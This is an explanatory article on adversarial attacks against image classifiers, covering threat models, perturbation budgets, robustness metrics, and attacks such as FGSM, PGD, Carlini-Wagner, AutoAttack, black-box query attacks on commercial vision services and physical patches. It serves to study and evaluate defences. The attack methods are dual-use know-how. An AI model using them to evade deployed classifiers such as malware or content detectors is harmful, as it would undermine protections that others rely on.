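# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers and whether training-based defences help

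## What is an adversarial example, and how is resistance to it measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person still sees what was there before. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading neural network of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved its colour values up or down by the same tiny amount, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person. The added pattern looks like coloured static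 on its own, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint image of a gibbon.

Two groups had published the effect the year before. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, altered a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier labelled it "7", and used the same method to get malicious PDF files past a detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep networks, where the changes could be too small to see, and coined the term "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that the network AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

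### What the classifier computes

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through layers of arithmetic that use millions of adjustable weights, and computes one score for each class. It then rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the "confidence" figures above, and the label is the class with the highest one.

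Training uses a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. For the original panda image, that is −ln(0.577), or 0.55. After the attack, the classifier's 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least −ln(0.007), or 4.96.

The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in the calculation changes. During training, the developer computes it with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss. This gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value, and the sign of each entry shows whether increasing that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. To get a particular wrong answer,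 the attacker changes the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in that answer. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of changing a picture of an airplane to raise the probability of "cat". The two attacks that come up most often, FGSM (one step along the gradient's signs) and PGD (many small steps), both use the pixel gradient.

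### The threat model

A claim that a classifier resists attack has no clear meaning unless it specifies which attacks. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

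An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong class (a targeted attack). *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks. Targeted attacks are harder because most wrong answers don't count as success. In some applications, only one kind of error matters. For example, someone attacking a malware detector wants malicious files to be classified as harmless, not the reverse.

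Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute the gradient directly. Black-box attackers have less information, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) groups them by what they have. Some can query the model and see its class probabilities, while others see only the final label. A third group never queries the model and instead builds adversarial examples on a substitute model. These examples often fool the target too. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, an attacker who had only 100 sample files and the detector's classifications of them evaded detection almost as often as one with full knowledge.

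Researchers should test defences against white-box attackers, even if real attackers will usually know less. Carlini and colleagues take this reasoning from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. A classifier that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse is not always true.

The attacker can normally add any perturbation to the image up to a fixed size, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Most attacks try to maximise the classifier's loss within that budget. Others look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the tester then counts how many of these perturbations are within the budget.

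### Norms, budgets and datasets

Most papers use one of two norms, or measures of size, for the perturbation δ, which has one entry δᵢ for each colour value in the image. The ℓ∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the straight-line length of δ.

Suppose an image has three values and an attacker changes them by +3, −4 and 0 grey levels. Researchers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is then 4/255, and the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16)/255, which is 5/255. If the attacker changes all three values by 4 levels, the ℓ∞ norm is still 4/255, but the ℓ2 norm grows to about 6.9/255. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so attackers tend to change nearly all of them.

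Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and ship, with 10,000 of the images kept for testing. ImageNet, in its standard version, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. Classifiers usually process these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Older papers also use MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.

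The standard ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so a colour value of 120 in a CIFAR-10 image may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted these limits for its public leaderboard because the true class should stay the same for every image within them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the leaderboard, and all the ℓ∞ models among them are still evaluated at the same two budgets.

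The leaderboard also has an ℓ2 track for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. The two kinds of budget allow quite different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But an ℓ2 attacker could use the whole 0.5 to shift a single value by 127 grey levels, or spread it evenly and shift every value by about 2.3 levels.

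Papers may state their budgets on different scales, so comparing them takes some care. The panda paper's ε of .007 is one grey level of an 8-bit image, because it is measured on GoogLeNet's internal scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be almost two grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues also used ε = .25 on MNIST, which is about 64 grey levels. They argue that people can still read the digits because each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, but a change of that size would be glaring on a photograph.

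Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone would notice an image shifting sideways by one pixel, yet the change can be large in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. A classifier that resists perturbations within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget may therefore still fail on other changes that a person would overlook. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms, arguing that a model that fails against such a tightly limited attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one.

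### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating this exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which makes it impractical at scale. Testers instead run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly.

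Published robust accuracy is an upper bound, because when an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, there may be none or the attack may have been too weak. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. Robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, for every entry, but AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 model, which Bunzel lists as the most robust on its track, has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A further attack designed around the model's unusual components lowers this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the model now in first place.

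Many papers report an attack success rate instead, the share of attacked images on which the attack causes an error. The trouble is the denominator. Dong and colleagues divide by the number of images that the classifier had right to begin with, which for untargeted attacks gives a simple conversion:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Other papers divide by all the test images and count those the classifier already got wrong as successes. Robust accuracy is then 1 minus the success rate. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking, as four CIFAR-10 entries from the RobustBench leaderboard show, all at 8/255. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

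| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate, correct images only | Success rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Large network, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% | 56.0% |
| Five-layer network, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| Current leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% | 26.3% |

The five-layer network classifies fewer images correctly under attack than the 2018 network, even though attacks succeed on a much smaller share of the images it initially gets right. This is because it misclassifies more than half of the images before any attack. If a paper reports a success rate but omits its denominator or the clean accuracy, readers can't calculate the robust accuracy.

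For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If an attack is meant to get a panda labelled as a gibbon and the image is labelled as a bucket instead, the attack counts as a failure even though the classifier was wrong. Subtracting a targeted success rate from 1 therefore usually overstates the model's robustness.

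### Worst cases and common corruptions

Images can also be degraded without an attacker, by sensor noise, fog, motion blur or heavy compression. These are called common corruptions. The standard test for them is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) by applying 75 corruptions to the ImageNet images. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. The score is accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over corruption types and severities.

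Corruption accuracy is an average over image damage that was not designed to fool the classifier, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation near each image. The best models on the RobustBench corruption track for CIFAR-10 score 92.78%, but comparing this with the 73.71% above therefore does not show that corruptions are the nearly solved part of one problem.

A classifier's accuracy can be far lower under worst-case changes than under random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random sampling is a bad way to find rare failures in any system. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.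 An attacker with access to a classifier's gradient can use it to search for failures directly instead of sampling at random.

So a defence can improve average performance without improving the worst case. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on random noise with the same maximum size as the attack barely changed the error rate, which was 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. They explain that the effects of random noise mostly cancel out, so the network rarely encounters a change in the one direction that causes errors.

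Resistance to small worst-case changes also does not guarantee resistance to fog, which can alter pixels by far more than 8 grey levels. Croce and colleagues did find that models trained against attacks, especially ℓ2 attacks, tended to do clearly better on CIFAR-10-C than an ordinary model. Because this is only a tendency among existing models, each defence still needs both tests.

### Spatial frequency, blur and shape bias

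Several proposed defences alter the spatial frequencies in the training images, which measure how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Fine detail such as fur or fabric weave is high-frequency, while the broad outline of an animal against the sky is mostly low-frequency.

Gaussian blur removes the high frequencies by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve, whose width, σ, sets the strength of the blur. With σ at one pixel, stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next keep only about 1% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep about 93%. The same σ is a much heavier blur on a 32-pixel thumbnail than on a 224-pixel photograph, because it removes more of the object's detail.

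Shape bias measures how much a classifier relies on shape rather than texture. Researchers show it pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin, and record its labels. If 60 answers out of 100 match either the shape or the texture, and 15 of those match the shape, the shape bias is 15/60, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 40 answers, so a classifier can have a high shape bias and still get most of these pictures wrong. The test also includes no adversarial attacks, so a rise in shape bias does not by itself show that robust accuracy has risen.

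## How do attackers find the perturbation?

A white-box attacker starts with an image x, its correct label y and a budget ε, and looks for the perturbation δ that raises the classifier's loss L the most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The colour values of the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the label stays the same until it flips, so it doesn't show which way to change the image. The attacker therefore tries to increase the loss, which changes gradually. A perturbation that raises the loss far enough usually flips the label as well.

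A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, so no practical method is guaranteed to find the true maximum. Different attacks approximate it in different ways.

### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as linear in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. If gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i, then

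L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker can't change L(x, y), so only the sum matters. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Applying this to every colour value gives

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|. A value with a tiny gradient moves just as far as one with a large gradient.

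Take a classifier with only two pixels, of brightness a and b. It computes the score s = 4a − 3b and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if s is negative. For the image (0.50, 0.60), s is 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the answer is "cat". Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03. There are four ways to use the full amount on both pixels:

| Change to a | Change to b | Change in s | New s | Label |
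|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.23 | cat |
| +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.21 | 0.41 | cat |
| −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.17 | cat |
| −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.21 | −0.01 | dog |

Only one of the four perturbations flips the label. FGSM finds it without trying the others by moving each pixel against the sign of its gradient. The gradient of s is (4, −3), so the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second.

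For a linear classifier like this one, the approximation is exact and FGSM gives the worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = .25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

### PGD: many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget, the update is

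xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. One run goes as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every colour value, to get a starting point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
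5. Go back to step 2, until the planned number of steps is complete.

Suppose a colour value is 120, the budget is 8 grey levels and each step is 2. The random start puts the value at 125. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of its gradient. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

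If the step size α is too small, the attack runs out of steps before it has increased the loss much, and if α is too large, the perturbation's values jump back and forth between their limits. Testers often run PGD several times per image from random starting points, because different runs can reach different local maxima of the loss. They count the attack as successful if any run causes an error.

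Mądry and colleagues used these attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist them, with a budget of 8 grey levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points. Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. That can't be real robustness, because an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square.

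PGD could still be missing much better perturbations. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at local maxima of the loss that were far apart, but the loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network, since AutoAttack lowers the public version's accuracy to 44.04%. On some other models, PGD's estimate of accuracy under attack has been wrong by tens of percentage points, and one common reason is the loss function.

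### Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the choice of loss

PGD looks for the most damaging perturbation of a given size. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looked instead for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class t. The ℓ2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′), 0 )

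The Z values are the logits, the class scores before the network rescales them into confidences. While another class outscores t, f is positive, and reducing it moves the image towards t. Once t has the top score, f is zero and the attack only has to shrink the perturbation.

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and reaching class t. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore try 20 values of c by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

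In the two-pixel example, the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is (−0.032, +0.024), with a length of 0.04. This is slightly shorter than the FGSM perturbation, whose length is 0.042, but it changes the first pixel by more than the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The smallest perturbation under one norm can therefore exceed the budget under another.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. With the logit version above, the attack succeeded on every image. It succeeded only 44% of the time for a typical target class when they calculated the same difference from the confidences. A version based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss, always succeeded but needed perturbations about 25% larger than the logit version did. Confidences work less well because they barely change when the image changes slightly and the network is very sure of its answer. Carlini and Wagner measured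 average gradients of about one-millionth near the original image and one-half near the adversarial example, so no single value of c worked along the whole path between them.

Cross-entropy can fail completely if the logits are large. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 5 points above the other, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. Multiplying all its logits by 10 changes none of its labels, but it raises the lead to 50 points and brings the confidence within about 2 × 10⁻²² of 1. The computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but following the gradient doesn't find them.

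Carlini and Wagner also tested attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with random target classes. FGSM reached the target class on only 2% of images, even though they let it use any step size. Taking many small steps raised this to 99%. Their own ℓ∞ attack succeeded every time, with an average budget of 0.006, or about 1.5 grey levels. Their attack is much slower than FGSM, but researchers still use it as a tougher benchmark, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

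### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on the step size and loss that the tester picks, and authors testing their own defence may pick badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which only requires the tester to set the number of steps.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry a colour value from one limit to the other. Each update also keeps part of the previous one, which smooths the path. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of two things has happened:

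- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far and continues from there. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

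Croce and Hein also replaced the loss with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It subtracts the largest other logit from the correct class's logit, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and negates it. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so large logits can't flatten the loss.

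The new loss mattered more than the new step rule. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two attacks that work differently, and counts an image as a failure if any of the four finds an adversarial example:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** covers the ordinary case, and it was the strongest of the attacks on classifiers with random components.
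- **Targeted APGD with DLR** catches models whose large logits flatten cross-entropy. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Nine separate attempts can find openings that one untargeted run misses. On one CIFAR-10 model, they lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.
- **Targeted FAB**, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two classes. It can succeed on some models where maximising the loss fails.
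- **Square Attack** uses only the model's scores, so a useless gradient doesn't affect it.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models: the network from Mądry et al. and three 2020 defences from Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. The budget is 8/255 for every model except Xiao et al.'s, which has an almost identical budget of 0.031.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
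|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on Mądry's network. On Pang's, a tester who used only cross-entropy would report 89% robust accuracy for a model with no measurable robustness. On Xiao's, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack that ignores gradients was the most effective of the four. For all but one of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

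AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by a wide margin when a defence has a weakness that its fixed set of attacks doesn't exploit. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that had 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%, and PGD adapted to the defence's design and randomness lowered it to 11.3%.

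### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can build a substitute. Papernot and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using only the labels the target returned. For a digit classifier, the attacker might start with ten pictures of each digit, get the target's labels for them and train a small network on the results. The attacker then shifts each picture in the direction that most changes the substitute's output, gets labels for the new pictures and trains again. After a few rounds, the two models have similar boundaries between the classes, and a white-box attack on the substitute often works on the target too. The attacker must choose the queries well. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to pick them, the substitute failed to learn.

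They attacked a network hosted by the online service MetaMind, and it misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to make a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of adversarial examples and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%.

Transfer is a much weaker test of a model trained to resist attacks. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% when they attacked it directly with seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they built the examples on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they built them on a copy that had only ordinary training.

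If the target returns scores as well as labels, the attacker can estimate the gradient by experiment. In the two-pixel example, raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 moves s from 0.20 to 0.24, so the slope is 4. Raising only b by the same amount moves s from 0.20 to 0.17, so the slope is −3. Doing this for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture would take at least that many queries for one gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), instead add a modest number of random patterns to the image, one at a time, and weight each pattern by its effect on the score. The average of the weighted patterns is their gradient estimate, which they use in PGD.

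They used this method to carry out the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the attack took roughly 20,000 queries for one image, with a perturbation budget of 25.5 grey levels, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

Trial and error can take fewer queries than estimating a gradient. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) picks a direction at random from a fixed set and either adds it to the image or subtracts it, using the classifier's scores as a guide. It takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

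*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by adding thin vertical stripes that move every colour value in the picture up or down by ε. It then recolours one randomly placed square at a time and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. With ε set to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, the attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on every picture the network had classified correctly in a sample of 1,000 from ImageNet, using 73 queries on average. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square raised the average to 339. On another undefended network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone often fooled it.

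Some services return only the winning label. An attacker can then start from an image that is already misclassified and gradually make it resemble the original. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*) starts from random noise or a picture of the target class. At each step it moves a little sideways and then a little closer to the original picture, keeping the result only if the label is still wrong. The image eventually looks like the original, but the classifier still misclassifies it.

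On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks, but each took about 1.2 million queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities. Most of the images in those tests needed much larger changes than the ImageNet ones, and some had slightly visible noise.

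*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes HopSkipJump, which needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump uses a binary search to find a point on the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, then tests small random changes to that point. It works out which way the boundary faces from which changes keep the correct label and which don't. The attack then steps in that direction, returns to the boundary closer to the original image, and repeats.

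### Why random noise is a weak test

Measuring accuracy on test images with random noise of size ε can overstate a classifier's robustness, because random noise often misses the perturbations that change the label. In the two-pixel example, noise that moves each pixel up or down by exactly 0.03 flips the label one time in four. If the noise can take any value from −0.03 to 0.03, it flips the label only about once in 864 tries, because only a tiny corner of the allowed square lies on the "dog" side. The average score over all that noise is still 0.2, the same as for the clean image.

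Random noise is less likely to fool a classifier when images have more pixels. For linear classifiers, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) that random noise must be about √d times larger than a worst-case change to cause an error, where d is the number of input values. Making the noise stronger doesn't solve the problem, because it tests larger changes than the original limit allows.

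Square Attack and the Boundary Attack also try random changes, but they keep the ones that help and build on them, while a noise test doesn't use the results of earlier trials.

### Physical attacks

Outside the laboratory, an attacker often can't edit the image file but can change what is in front of the camera. Papernot, Jha and colleagues altered a digital picture of a stop sign so that a network classified it as a yield sign, and suggested that stickers or paint on a real sign could have a similar effect. They cite earlier physical attacks that succeeded against an image classifier and a face-recognition system.

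One common attack uses an adversarial patch, a printed design that covers a small part of the scene. The attacker can make the patch as conspicuous as they like, so only its area is limited, not the change to each pixel. The patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated views, using gradients as before. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure resistance to such a patch, because the patch can change the pixels it covers by 100 grey levels or more.

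## Why are accurate image classifiers so easy to fool?

A classifier can label 95% of test images correctly and still have an adversarial example within a few grey levels of nearly every one. An image designed to fool one network often fools another, and the two often agree on the wrong label. An early guess, that attacks exploit quirks each network picks up separately during training, doesn't explain this. Combining many networks should also make such quirks cancel out, but when Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve MNIST networks trained from different random starting points, an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of images. Researchers have since proposed several other explanations, most of which are compatible with one another.

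### Many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score, Σ wᵢxᵢ, from n pixel values. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the change in the score averages zero and has a typical size of ε√(Σ wᵢ²). When all the weights have the same size m, this typical size is εm√n, so the worst-case change, εmn, is √n times as large. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388.

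With weights of size 0.01 and a change of one grey level, for example, the worst-case change moves the score by 5.9, while a random change moves it by about 0.015. Real weights vary in size, which lowers the ratio between these two effects somewhat, to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, although the networks aren't linear overall. To test the idea, they made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to two simpler models. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, did so 54.3% of the time. Its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the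 deep network, but it was poor at classifying digits in general.

The number of inputs can't fully explain why classifiers are easy to fool. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, enlarged MNIST digits to 3,072 values each, the same number as in a CIFAR-10 image. They trained 20 networks of each of three designs on each dataset. After an adjustment for clean accuracy, the digit networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack. They then blended digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, and networks trained to name the digit were generally more robust than those trained to name the object. The study used only FGSM, so the true gaps may differ, but the comparison shows that the task matters as well as the image size. The worst-case effect, εmn, also need not grow with the number of inputs, because the weights may shrink as pixels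 are added. It is unchanged if a network has four times as many inputs and weights a quarter of the size.

The linear part of the explanation has problems too. If deep networks were linear within the perturbation budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step and PGD's twenty steps would do no better. But on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the extra steps lowered accuracy by about ten points. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) also points out that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Even where the arithmetic holds, it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

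### Predictive features that people don't use

Ilyas and colleagues argue that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

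Their main experiment tests whether such patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with correct labels.

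In one version, they picked the wrong class at random. In the second, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog got the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of the second version would call dogs frogs. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine groups of animals. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean test images.

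| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that also holds for ordinary images. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, since separately trained networks are likely to learn the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second kind of dataset, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from it.

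Gabriel Goh of OpenAI suggested that robust features might explain part of the result, because a perturbation towards "frog" could contain faint traces of them, such as a slight shift in overall colour. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on clean images after training on the random-label set, so some of the 63.3% may come from such traces. After training on the next-class set, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower.

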